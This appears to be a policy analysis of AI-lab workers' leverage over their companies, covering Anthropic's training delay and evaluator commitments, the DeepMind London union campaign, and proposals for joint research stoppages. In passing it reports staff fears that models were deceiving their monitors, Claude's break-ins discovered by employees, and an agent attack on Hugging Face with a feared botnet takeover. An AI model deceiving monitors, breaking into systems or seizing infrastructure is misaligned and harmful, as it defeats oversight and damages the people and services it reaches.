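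Lifland was more enthusiastic about the 14-day wait, which applies to each new model, whereas the training delay happens once. He estimated that if Anthropic kept up the wait for as long as AI was accelerating its own development, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the same milestones by about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. These forecasts are very uncertain, and Lifland, who would prefer a pause as soon as possible, considers even the longest wait too short.

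Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. His view is compatible with Lifland's estimate. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, six weeks would use up half of it, and a rival could still reach the same capabilities at almost the same date. The delay may therefore set Anthropic back considerably while giving the world very little extra time.

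Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November schedule. Anthropic will also decide for itself when the work is good enough to resume. METR's staff might be able to check some of this from inside the company.

### Did staff cause the slowdown?

The Axios report cannot have caused the training delay. In its October 26 prospectus, Anthropic had already said that it had "recently" chosen to put off pretraining a new model for more than a month, according to Tech Trenches. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* shows that Anthropic also mentioned the delay to Axios before the report came out. The report may have affected the timing or content of Amodei's essay. In the prospectus, Anthropic said the delay was to protect against theft of the model. In November, Amodei added alignment as a reason, which was closer to the staff's concerns.

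Employees might still have pressed privately for a delay before October, but the new measures only loosely match their reported demands. Staff feared that models were deceiving their monitors, whereas Anthropic paused general releases to get better at catching misuse by customers. Some staff wanted training to stop, but Amodei wrote in the same essay that stopping would be infeasible and undesirable.

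Coxon's resignation is more likely to have influenced the September essay, since Amodei published it four days later and publicly agreed with him. But Amodei did not name Coxon in the essay. He attributed his change of mind "over the last few months" to the speed at which AI was now helping to build better AI and to the attack on Hugging Face. Altman said that pacing had been a primary topic of discussion at OpenAI "in recent weeks", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Chief executives seldom credit someone who has just embarrassed them, so their silence about Coxon is weak evidence that he had no influence. Pachocki's remarks are stronger evidence, because he made them before Coxon resigned.

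The content of the promise also suggests that Amodei already had a plan. Coxon had called for coordination and perhaps a temporary ban on improving capabilities. Anthropic instead offered access to outside evaluators, which nobody had demanded that week. The offer makes more sense if executives had been considering it for some time. Anthropic was also preparing the largest flotation on record and would have wanted its lawyers to review the idea first.

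Coxon probably affected when Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators more than whether it did. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto called the timing of the essay impeccable, partly because the resignation had made AI safety a mainstream concern. At a rough guess, Anthropic had a 90% chance of making the commitment by the end of 2026, and would have had an 80% chance if Coxon had left quietly and nobody had posted in his support. The chance of an announcement by mid-September might have fallen much further, from 70% to 30%.

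Staff also have a slower influence through recruitment, which Amodei describes in his November essay. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they think it will help them get hired. But if Amodei is even partly right, a researcher who joined Anthropic for its safety record and left within the year damaged one of its main advantages in recruitment.

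### The incident and what executives already believed

Among the possible reasons for the commitments, the attack on Hugging Face has the strongest support in Amodei's own words. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with the same faults could use a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He asked every frontier company to act as if the incident had been its own, and acknowledged that Anthropic had experienced similar but less severe incidents. The evaluators he proposed would report incidents and inspect training, where OpenAI's supervision had failed.

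The timing fits less well. Amodei waited more than seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. But the gap is shorter than it looks, because he relied on an investigation that METR did not publish until August 26.

Amodei had also been moving in this direction before July. In his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argued that the evidence of AI's power and risk had become "undeniable", with Claude Mythos Preview as the main example (The Context, *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'*, 2026). He wanted governments to be able to intervene when a company deployed a dangerous model. Anthropic called for a global pause mechanism that month.

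But long-standing belief cannot be the whole explanation, because Anthropic's executives had loosened their own rules earlier in the year. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards it needs for more capable models. Until February 24, the policy contained an unconditional promise to pause if capabilities outran those safeguards. According to Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted*, the new version provides for a pause only if Anthropic's leaders judge both that the company is ahead in the race and that the danger is material. The policy's justification was the familiar argument that pausing alone could leave the world less safe.

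By October, the same executives had delayed a training run without waiting for anyone else. The summer's incidents and the acceleration in AI research are the most likely reasons they changed their minds. Without the attack on Hugging Face or the disclosures that followed it, the chance of a commitment to embedded evaluators by the end of the year might have been 50% instead of 90%. With a more typical chief executive in Amodei's place, it might have been 40%. Altman, Musk and Hassabis all endorsed the plan quickly, but none had proposed it.

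Executives' beliefs also depend on what their staff tell them. Anthropic's employees found Claude's break-ins, and its researchers measured how much Claude was speeding up their work. Both of Amodei's stated reasons therefore rest partly on evidence from employees who lacked his authority. Ordinary staff may have persuaded him more through their everyday work than through any protest, but there is no good way to measure this.

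### Commercial and political interest

Amodei's critics noticed that he was proposing to limit a race his own company was winning. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, had just finished two profitable quarters and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. The American Conservative, like critics of the July letter, objected that safety rules keep out new competitors. A slowdown would also tend to preserve whatever lead Anthropic had.

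Those incentives are real, but they explain the publicity better than the policies. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue, and a company that only wanted to impress investors would be unlikely to volunteer a delay. Offering to slow down was not an easy way to please the government either, since President Trump rejected a slowdown within days of the September essay.

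On the other hand, Anthropic gave up little that it could have sold that autumn. It delayed a model that customers had not seen. According to Tech Trenches, it still released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading.

Investors do not seem to have minded the delay. Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price for the first time on the morning of the Axios report, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*. They rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, but the rise is weak evidence of how investors reacted to the essay, because the index provider MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes that day, which obliged some funds to buy them.

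There is more direct evidence of a political motive. Amodei said the November measures demonstrated Anthropic's belief in the principles he wanted Congress to adopt. Legislators are more likely to impose a 60-day wait if a leading company has already tried a 14-day one, and a law would bind Google, which had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. Wanting rivals to face the same limits is self-interested, but Amodei would also want this if he sincerely feared a race, and his essays are consistent with both motives.

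Amodei has said he will extend the training delay if he is not satisfied with the safety work by January. The employees who want training to stop altogether have no formal role in that decision.

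## The union campaign at Google DeepMind in London

Some of Google DeepMind's staff in London want a formal role in the company's decisions and are seeking it through union representation. In May 2026 they asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite, as their representatives. Google refused, and months of talks produced no agreement. On November 12 the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the British tribunal that can require an employer to recognise a union.

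If the campaign succeeds, DeepMind would become the first frontier AI laboratory with a recognised union. But the law would only require Google to negotiate over pay, hours and holidays, and the organisers mainly want to change Google's military contracts.

### A campaign about military work

CWU and Unite had campaigned across Google's British workforce before, mostly over ordinary grievances. Unite the Union's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* cites layoffs in 2023, reorganisations, pay and disciplinary procedures. The two unions also made an earlier application concerning Google UK to the Central Arbitration Committee, which published *CAC Outcome* (2025). The application had not led to recognition by May 2026, when DeepMind told Fortune (2026) that neither it nor Google UK had a recognised union.

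The DeepMind campaign began in February 2025, after Alphabet deleted its pledge not to build AI weapons, according to *Google DeepMind Unionization Talks Are Off to a Rocky Start* (Khalili, 2026). Google's firing of American protesters in 2024 had already helped turn one engineer, Sofia Liguori, into an organiser. Liguori, who resigned in October 2026, told an interviewer that she first heard of Google's Israeli cloud contract because of the firings, HR NEWS reported. London had no protest movement at the time. A colleague who was leaving on ethical grounds later introduced her to the union organisers.

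The 98% vote for recognition that news outlets reported in May included only CWU members at DeepMind, and people who have already joined a union can be expected to want it recognised. If 150 of 1,000 employees had been members, for example, 98% of them would have been 147 people, less than 15% of the workforce. Google was therefore right to tell Fortune that staff as a whole had not voted to unionise.

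Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* lists four demands:

1. an end to the use of Google's AI by Israel and the US military;
2. the return of the commitment not to make AI weapons or surveillance tools;
3. an independent body to oversee ethics;
4. a right for each employee to refuse, on moral grounds, to contribute to a project.

The first two would cost Google business that its executives want. The fourth would let individuals step aside while the company kept its contracts.

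### Refusal, talks and an application

The unions addressed their letter to Debbie Weinstein, the head of Google UK, and gave her ten working days to reply. One DeepMind employee told The National that executives had ignored two petitions with hundreds of signatures each, and that staff might stop improving Gemini if Google ignored the union too (*Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military*, 2026).

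Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) reported that on May 20 Google declined to recognise the unions "to bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday". Google offered instead to negotiate through a state-backed conciliation service. Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) pointed out that the offer delayed any attempt to force recognition by opening a negotiating period of 20 working days. That period would normally have ended in mid-June, but the first meeting took place on July 1.

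DeepMind sent human resources staff to the meeting but no senior executives. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, called the meeting "a time-wasting exercise". A company spokesperson told Khalili that the appropriate people had attended and that the two sides had agreed on a process for defining whom the unions wanted to represent.

An employee read out a letter in which colleagues accused Google of closing or reconfiguring internal chat groups and preventing staff from replying to company-wide messages about the union. Human resources staff interrupted the reading twice. DeepMind answered that employees had other ways to discuss their views. The accusation is at least consistent with Google's behaviour after the Maven protest, when it restricted where staff could organise.

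By November the unions had given up on a voluntary agreement. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), a summary of a report by WIRED, quotes Chadfield as saying management had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Tom Hewett, a DeepMind spokesperson, said the company had acted in good faith and had listened to staff on both sides. The organisers emailed all UK staff on the day of the application, asking for "a say in how AI is developed and deployed".

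### The agreement with Prospect

Ten days earlier, Google had agreed to let a different union, Prospect, recruit at Google's British offices, including King's Cross in London, according to *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026). Google did not agree to bargain with Prospect.

Britain had just given unions a legal right to seek access to workplaces. Law360's *Google Inks Deal With Prospect Union Under New UK Rules* reports that Google reached the agreement only days after the rules took effect. The new law therefore explains the agreement much better than any change in Google's attitude toward unions.

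Prospect could eventually complicate the other unions' campaign. The committee cannot accept an application if another union already has a bargaining agreement covering even one worker in the group. If two unions with enough members file competing applications, the committee must reject both. Prospect's present agreement covers only access, so it does not block the other unions' application.

### How a union wins recognition in Britain

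Central Arbitration Committee's *Statutory Recognition*, a guide to the rules for applications received from October 30, 2026, describes the process. For a company the size of Google, it has five main steps:

1. The union asks the employer in writing for recognition. The employer has 10 working days to answer. If it offers to negotiate, the two sides get another 20, which they can agree to extend.
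2. If they reach no agreement, the union can apply to the committee. A panel of three people has 10 working days to decide whether to accept the application. At least 10% of the workers in the bargaining unit, meaning the group the union wants to represent, must already be members.
3. The employer and the union have 20 working days to agree on the bargaining unit. If they cannot, the panel has 10 more to decide. It considers several factors, but above all whether the unit is compatible with effective management.
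4. If most workers in the unit are members, the panel normally declares the union recognised without a ballot. Otherwise it gives 10 working days' notice of a secret ballot and appoints an independent person, who has 20 working days to hold it.
5. The union wins if it gets a majority of the votes cast. The two sides then try to agree on a procedure for bargaining, and if they fail, the committee imposes one that is legally enforceable.

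The process became easier for unions on April 6, 2026, a month before the DeepMind request. Until then, a union had to show at the start, usually with a petition, that most of the workers were likely to support it. It then needed "yes" votes from a majority of those voting and from at least 40% of everyone in the unit. The Central Arbitration Committee's *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026) explains that the initial show of support and the 40% threshold are no longer required.

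The change to the ballot rules could decide the result at DeepMind. Steinhorn says the organisers hope more than half of the about 1,200 eligible staff will vote. If 600 did, the unions would now need 301 votes. Under the old rules they would have needed 480, or four-fifths of those voting.

The rules may also help the unions reach people who have never joined. Once the panel accepts an application, the union has five working days to request access to the workers. It can also pay an independent person to send them its material, for which the employer has to supply their home addresses. If an employer threatens or dismisses workers to influence the outcome, and then disobeys the committee's order to put things right, the committee can declare the union recognised.

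### Whether the committee has ordered a ballot

Reports differ on how close a ballot is. On December 1, Steinhorn wrote that DeepMind's London employees would soon vote in an "upcoming union election". WIRED's report on the application, as summarised by Bot Mutiny, said only that staff expected a ballot in the coming months. Neither account mentions an order from the committee, so the organisers were probably describing a vote they expected.

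The timetable supports this. The panel's first 10 working days ended on November 26, though it can extend that period. If the two sides dispute the bargaining unit and every stage takes its full standard length, the process would take 70 working days and end in late February 2027. It might go faster if the two sides settled which workers to include during their summer talks. WIRED put the group at roughly 1,000 staff in product-focused roles, while Steinhorn put it at 1,200, so who belongs in it may still be in dispute.

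Contested cases can take much longer. The CWU applied in May 2025 to represent workers at an Apple shop in Cambridge. More than a year later, in June 2026, the committee declared that the union was not entitled to recognition, according to the Central Arbitration Committee's *Recognition Decision* (2026).

A ballot may also be unnecessary. In the year to March 2026, the Central Arbitration Committee held 11 ballots and recognised unions without one in 16 cases, according to its *2025/26 Annual Report* (2026). Unions and employers also reached 19 voluntary agreements. DeepMind's unions could win recognition without a ballot by recruiting a majority of the staff, or Google could decide to negotiate before anyone votes.

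### Pay, hours and holidays

Employees told Steinhorn that DeepMind's managers at first argued that unions were undemocratic. The managers now argue that a recognised union could negotiate about matters such as pay and hours, but not about which contracts the company accepts or what technology it builds.

The managers are right about what a union can legally force them to discuss. The committee's guide limits statutory bargaining to pay, hours and holidays, plus "any other matters agreed by the parties". The employer must also consult the union about training for employees (not the training of AI models). The unions accepted the same limits in their earlier campaign. Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* asked staff to support bargaining over "Pay, Hours & Holidays".

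Even if the managers are right that Google could refuse to discuss military work, it would still be free to agree to all four demands. A union might persuade it to grant some of them in exchange for cooperation on another subject. For example, if DeepMind wanted researchers to accept a new bonus system, the union could offer its support if the company let staff decline weapons projects. Google would then have a reason to consider the demand.

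The right to refuse work has the best chance because it is closest to an ordinary employment term. The Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992 includes the allocation of work among employees in its general definition of collective bargaining, which is wider than the three subjects a recognised union can insist on. British law protects a union when it calls a strike only if the dispute is mainly about matters in that wider definition. A strike over who has to work on a military project would therefore be more likely to be protected than one over whether Google should have the customer at all.

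### The limits in American law

Most employees of the American AI companies would organise under the National Labor Relations Act of 1935. If a majority of a group of workers choose a union, the employer must bargain in good faith over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment". That phrase covers more than the British list, but the Supreme Court has excluded many business decisions from it, and the employer does not have to agree to anything.

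Two cases show which business decisions an employer must bargain over. In *Fibreboard* (1964), the court held that a manufacturer had to bargain before replacing its maintenance workers with a contractor's employees. In *First National Maintenance* (1981), a cleaning company had ended its contract with a nursing home and dismissed the employees who worked there. The court held that the company had to bargain over the effects on those workers, but not over its decision to drop the customer. American staff would therefore struggle to show that Google must bargain over whether to keep a customer.

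The same cases are more promising for employees whose jobs AI might take. Kyriakoudes (2024) argues that replacing unionised workers with AI resembles the subcontracting in *Fibreboard*, so employers should have to bargain over it. The courts have not settled this. Rutgers University's *How Labor Movements May Help Rebalance Power in the Technology Sector* describes research that found organisers were constrained by AI's "ambiguous status as a subject of bargaining". The researchers wanted the law to treat AI more broadly as a permissive subject, which the two sides may discuss but neither can insist on.

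The American Act also excludes supervisors, including people who use independent judgement to hire, discipline or direct others. The Supreme Court has also excluded managers, and in 1980 it ruled that professors at Yeshiva University were managers because they effectively set academic policy. A senior researcher who runs a team or decides what a laboratory studies could lose protection for similar reasons. Employees with the most informal influence over an AI company's policy may therefore have the weakest right to organise.

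Strikes are riskier too. Since *Mackay Radio* (1938), employers have been able to hire permanent replacements for people who strike over pay or conditions. Those strikers keep a claim to suitable vacancies but may wait a long time for one. Employees who strike over something unrelated to their working conditions can lose even that protection, and the company may dismiss them.

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* is more hopeful, mainly because leading researchers are so hard to replace that a company would want to negotiate with them even if the law didn't require it. The essay also argues that many safety questions are workplace questions, such as whistleblower protection, staffing of safety teams, and AI research that would automate the researchers' own jobs. Two employees who act together on such a question have some legal protection even without a recognised union.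 According to the essay, staff at AI companies are unlikely to seek official recognition, which would let them force an employer to bargain but would restrict campaigning on issues unrelated to work.

That argument is persuasive for a few dozen famous researchers, but much less so for a recruiter or an engineer whose visa depends on the job. The workplace argument also applies less well to military contracts than to automation.

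Google's American staff already have a union, though the company doesn't recognise it. The Alphabet Workers Union, which employees formed in 2021, represents more than 1,000 workers and has negotiated agreements for some of Google's contractors. In November 2026 it organised a petition, signed by hundreds of workers, against a plan to block schools from Google Search if they turned off Gemini's AI tools. Executives acknowledged the petition but answered none of its specific demands, according to Mother Jones' *Google workers tell their employer not to punish schools* (2026). The school districts of New York, Los Angeles and Chicago were already discussing other search engines, so if Google gives way, its customers will probably deserve more credit than its staff.

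### What recognition would change

A recognised union at DeepMind would meet managers regularly under a procedure that Google could not end at will. In 2026 Google ignored petitions and sent human resources staff to the first recognition talks. Recognition would make it harder for Google to ignore staff on pay and hours, and would give them a standing organisation for raising other issues.

Union recognition would do less to reveal what Google does for armed forces. British employers must give a recognised union certain information it needs for bargaining, and the union can complain to the Central Arbitration Committee if they do not. But this duty covers only subjects on which the union is entitled to bargain, so staff could not use it to see the Pentagon contract.

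Even a right to refuse military work might change policy only slightly. If 100 of 1,200 employees declined a project, Google could give it to some of the other 1,100. The military also uses Gemini, a general-purpose model. An engineer who makes Gemini better at reasoning may improve it for the Pentagon without joining a military project. The right would have to cover work on Gemini itself to affect the contracts, and Google would resist that much harder.

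At a rough guess, Google has a 30% chance of giving London staff a written right to decline military projects by the end of 2028 if the unions win recognition, and a 10% chance if they don't. With recognition, the chance that Google gives up its classified work for the Pentagon might rise only from 2% to 3%, because executives in California control that contract and DeepMind's London staff make up less than 1% of Alphabet's workforce. The unions' best hope of winning more is DeepMind's fear of losing researchers. Employees told Steinhorn the fear is so strong that the company has had no layoffs in years.

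The unions could also lose. On November 26, British staff of the video game company Rockstar Games voted 75.3% to 24.7% against recognising a union, on a turnout of 93.2%, according to Inquisitr's *Rockstar Games' U.K. staff vote 75.3% against union recognition* (2026). The comparison with DeepMind is loose, because Rockstar had fired 31 union members a year earlier and the ballot coincided with the release of Grand Theft Auto VI. Still, the vote shows that a union can be active among skilled technology workers and fall far short of majority support.

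If CWU and Unite lost, they could not apply again for substantially the same group of DeepMind workers for three years, until about 2030. Some organisers think they must act now, before Google can claim that AI can replace them.

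## Proposals for a joint work stoppage, and whether AI could replace the strikers

Researchers could slow an AI company down by stopping work together, without winning a vote or persuading an executive. But many of them are building systems meant to do their own jobs. In *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, Lovely argues that if they succeed, they will lose their leverage before anyone else does.

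Supporters of a joint work stoppage proposed several versions in 2026, but none seems to have gone beyond talk by early December. Some researchers may have only a year or two in which a strike would still hurt their companies.

### What people have proposed

Under a conditional pledge, a researcher promises to stop making models more capable for K months, but only if at least N people at each leading company promise the same. A proposal that circulated online in 2026 left both numbers open. Participants could take holiday or unpaid leave, or keep working but do only safety research. A website would show how many people had signed at each company, without naming the companies. The idea drew partly on an agreement among biologists to halt work towards mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules. The proposer could not organise the pledge and wanted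 to survey researchers first.

A resignation contract would be a bigger commitment. Staff would all sign the same promise to resign if their company crossed stated limits. A third party would keep the names secret, tell the employer how many people had signed, and perhaps judge whether the company had crossed a limit. The contract is meant to help a researcher who joins a company for its safety promises and privately tells a manager that she will quit if it breaks them. If the company then breaks them, her departure alone is unlikely to change anything, but if she stays, her next threat will be less convincing.

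Staff at Google DeepMind in London have threatened a research strike, in which they would stop improving Gemini. They had apparently not gone on strike by the autumn, since Sofia Liguori regretted that they hadn't.

The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff began as an informal project to create "stronger safeguards" and help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments", according to The Irish Times. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced it two days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and urged people who kept their jobs to ask "how to use your leverage in staying". Astral Codex Ten says the coalition supports employees who want to organise while it looks into doing more. It appears to have no strike plan of its own.

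| Proposal | What staff would do | What would trigger it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional pledge | Stop capabilities work for K months | N signatures at each company | Idea only |
| Resignation contract | Resign together | The company crosses a stated limit | Idea only |
| Research strike at DeepMind | Stop improving Gemini | Google keeps ignoring staff | Threatened |
| Coalition of Concerned AI Staff | Get help with organising | None | Exists |

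Miners who strike for higher pay go back to work when they get it, but researchers who stop because safety work has fallen behind are asking their employer to give up the work it hired them for, possibly for years. Limiting the stoppage to K months gives it an end, but also lets executives wait it out. The pledge might therefore influence governments more than employers. Signing the *Pacing the Frontier* letter in July carried almost no risk, whereas someone who promises to stop work could lose their job, so a few hundred such promises would be better evidence of how worried researchers are.

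### Who goes first

Many researchers might join a stoppage if enough colleagues did. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) why it is hard to predict what such people will do. In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will.

Suppose ten researchers have thresholds of 0 through 9, one each. The researcher with threshold 0 walks out alone, which is enough for the one with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the one with threshold 2, and this continues until all ten have stopped work.

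If the researcher with threshold 1 were slightly more cautious and needed two others to strike first, the first researcher would still walk out, but nobody else would follow just one person. The average threshold would rise only from 4.5 to 4.6, but the number of strikers would fall from ten to one. An executive who saw only one striker might wrongly conclude that the other nine were content.

The chain could restart if a senior signatory, such as a well-known research leader, joined unconditionally. Two people would then be on strike, which is enough for both researchers with threshold 2 to join. That would make four, and the rest would follow. But executives who sign a letter to the government are unlikely to strike against their own company, so the leader would probably have to be someone like Evan Hubinger, who runs alignment research at Anthropic and publicly agreed with Coxon.

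Confidential counting could do the same without anyone going first. Suppose the ten researchers give their thresholds to a trusted third party, who announces a stoppage only when it would satisfy everyone taking part. Since nobody needs more than nine colleagues to join them, all ten could strike together, even though they would not have reached a full strike by joining one at a time.

The trigger can be far lower than ten. If the pledge takes effect at three signatures, the researcher with threshold 0 and the two with threshold 2 can sign safely, and their walkout leads the others to join. A trigger of two would fail because only one person would sign. Callisto, a system for reporting sexual assault, already uses encryption in a similar way, so that a lawyer learns of a case only once enough people have named the same person.

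Even with a secret count, a stoppage is fragile if people change their minds. Suppose all ten stop work and the researcher with threshold 5 then goes back. The one with threshold 9 now has only eight companions and goes back too, which leaves too few for the one with threshold 8. This continues until only five people are still on strike. Organisers would therefore want a trigger well above the number of strikers they need, although a higher trigger is harder to reach.

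Requiring N signatures at every company makes that problem much worse. The pledge proposal listed seven companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek in China, where staff might face pressure from the government as well as their employer. If each company had an 80% chance of getting N signatures, independently of the others, the chance that all seven would succeed is only 21%. With three companies the chance would be 51%, but staff at the other four could keep working.

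### Limits that both sides can read

The limits in a resignation contract must be serious enough that people would give up their shares over them, but not so serious that the company reaches them only when it is too late. They also have to be clear, and one of Anthropic's own limits shows how hard that is.

Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). The company plans to have stronger security and internal monitoring in place by then. In August it said its models had not reached the threshold. In November METR estimated that progress was about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already, Zvi Mowshowitz reports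 in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Staff who had promised to resign at that point would have had to decide whether to give up several million dollars on the basis of such an uncertain estimate.

Executives could also work around the agreement's wording. If staff had agreed to resign when the company released a model that failed a safety test, the company could keep the model for internal use or choose an easier test. Broader wording, such as "acts recklessly", would cover both cases but lead to arguments about whether each decision was reckless. A third party could settle those arguments only if the signatories trusted its judgment enough to resign because of it.

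### What strikers would risk

The conditional pledge could be much cheaper for staff than the resignation contract. For example, an employee one year into a four-year, $4 million grant would have $3 million still to vest. If the company let her take three months' unpaid leave and paused her vesting, she would receive all of that stock three months late. If it dismissed her, she would lose the $3 million. With a 20% chance of dismissal, her expected loss would be $600,000, not counting missed salary.

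A company can also pay people to stay. DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google in 2017 because they worried about what it would do with their technology. Google raised the pay and stock awards of the founders and their staff, and they stayed, according to a *New York Times* account that Lovely quotes.

In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers whom it accused of leaking information about its experiments. Astral Codex Ten says the accusations now appear to be false. Whether or not they are, such firings can give staff throughout the industry reason to wait for more people to join an open stoppage before joining themselves.

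Visa holders have the most to fear from dismissal, since they may have only 60 days to find another sponsor. They make up a good part of the workforce. MacroPolo's Global AI Talent Tracker suggests that about two-thirds of the top AI researchers in the United States were educated abroad, though many of them will since have become permanent residents or citizens. Supporters of the resignation contract suggested that nonprofits could hire those who quit, because some nonprofits are exempt from the annual limit on H-1B visas. The exemption would help less than it seems to, because people who already hold an H-1B have usually been counted towards the limit and need not be counted again. A nonprofit would find it harder to provide real work and salaries for dozens of people within weeks.

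Some staff may not want to stop work. A participant in *Unions for AI safety?*, an online discussion, thought most researchers and engineers might want AI to advance at least as fast as their executives want it to, because they find the work exciting or own shares in the company. The participant recalled people leaving Google for companies like OpenAI because Google was too cautious.

### Rivals that keep working

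A strike at one company might only change which company is ahead. If the nearest rival is four months behind, a complete six-month stoppage would put that rival in front. This is the strongest reason to organise across companies. Staff may be better placed than executives to do this, because companies that agree to slow down risk breaking antitrust law.

Astral Codex Ten argues that the law gives groups of workers more freedom than companies to make agreements with each other. In its hypothetical example, OpenAI orders researchers to build a looped transformer, a design whose reasoning is harder for people to monitor, arguing that Anthropic will build one otherwise. OpenAI's staff could ask their counterparts at Anthropic whether they would strike if Anthropic tried to build one. If they would, both groups could refuse, and neither company would have to worry about the other building one.

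The essay concedes that this example may be at the edge of what is legal, especially if the two chief executives were quietly behind it. Meta or DeepSeek could still build the design. But the plan suits a stoppage better than a general demand to slow down, because staff would refuse one identifiable project and could keep doing the rest of their jobs. Its weak point is that OpenAI's researchers would have to trust people at a rival company to give up work, and perhaps stock, for an agreement no court would enforce.

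At a rough guess, there is a 5% chance that a tenth of the researchers at any two frontier companies will jointly stop work before the end of 2027. It is several times more likely that a few dozen people will refuse to work on one project.

### What losing a fifth of the researchers would cost

Suppose a company has 100 equally productive researchers and 20 of them stop work for three months. If AI does 10% of the research and people do the other 90%, the company loses a fifth of that 90%, or 18% of its research output, and falls about 16 days behind. If AI does 80% of the research, the company loses a fifth of the remaining 20%, or 4% of its output, and falls less than four days behind.

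This arithmetic assumes that AI keeps doing its share of the work when people leave. If every AI agent needs a researcher to choose its experiments and check its results, the strikers' agents stop too, and the company loses 20% of its output regardless of AI's share of the work. But the 80 researchers who stayed could take over some of those agents, so the loss would fall between these two estimates.

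A high share of AI-written code is poor evidence that staff have lost their leverage, because a researcher who directs 50 agents may be harder to replace than one who wrote all her code by hand. She loses leverage when the agents can decide what to do next without her.

The loss would also depend on who went on strike, since the strikers would not be a random fifth of the staff. If they included most of the people who know how to rescue a failing training run, the company could lose far more than 20%. If they were mainly safety researchers, its customers might notice almost nothing, and the stoppage would hold back the work the strikers most wanted done.

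### How much AI can do without them

Programming is the part of the job where staff at AI companies have become easiest to replace. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 455* that the "vast majority" of people he met at frontier laboratories now coded entirely through AI and increasingly used it to write tests and check the results too.

The best evidence about the rest is METR's November study of Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that after 11 weeks of work, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the doubling. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, according to Rodriguez, though Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure.

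METR also found that human researchers were still in control and mostly used AI as an assistant. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, noted METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model. So the agents still needed their researchers in the autumn of 2026, but METR saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon".

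Staff using Anthropic's best internal model gave a much higher figure, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. If that were literally true of the whole company, a tenth of the staff could do all the work that everyone had done without AI, and a strike by a fifth of employees would hardly matter.

There are good reasons to discount the number. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and thought it gave little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions. Anthropic's staff had also reported a fourfold productivity gain from an earlier model, Mythos. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interpreted this as AI helping as much as if every technical employee did four hours' work in each hour, including time spent thinking and in meetings, and considered that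 very unlikely.

AI can make individual staff much faster while making the company only modestly faster, because the work it doesn't speed up becomes a bottleneck. Suppose AI makes half of a research project 12 times faster and leaves the other half unchanged. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.5/12 = 0.54 of the original time, so it goes only 1.85 times as fast. Staff who do the unchanged half, which might include choosing which result to pursue, would keep nearly all their leverage in a strike.

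Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* suggests the same division of labour. In its two case studies, agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases is a very small sample, and models have improved since the summer. Most tests of AI's research ability use tasks whose answers are easy to check, which may make researchers look more replaceable than they are.

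Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has tried to make the question more precise by dividing a frontier company's research into more than sixty tasks and rating how far AI has automated each one, from 0 to 5. It calls the list a first attempt. Such a list would help strike organisers, because twenty strikers whose tasks are rated near 0 could hold up a project that two hundred striking programmers could not.

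The company's position also improves during a strike. To make up for losing 20% of the staff, the remaining 80% must become 25% more productive. If Anthropic's rate of progress had nearly doubled at a steady pace over the past year, a 25% gain would have taken about four months. A short strike might still hurt, but after a few months better AI could have replaced the missing work, unless the strikers were the ones improving the AI.

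### If chips are the limit

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If a company has more good ideas than chips to test them on, the researchers who keep working can use the strikers' chips, and the company loses very little. A strike harms the company a great deal if it has spare chips but too few good ideas.

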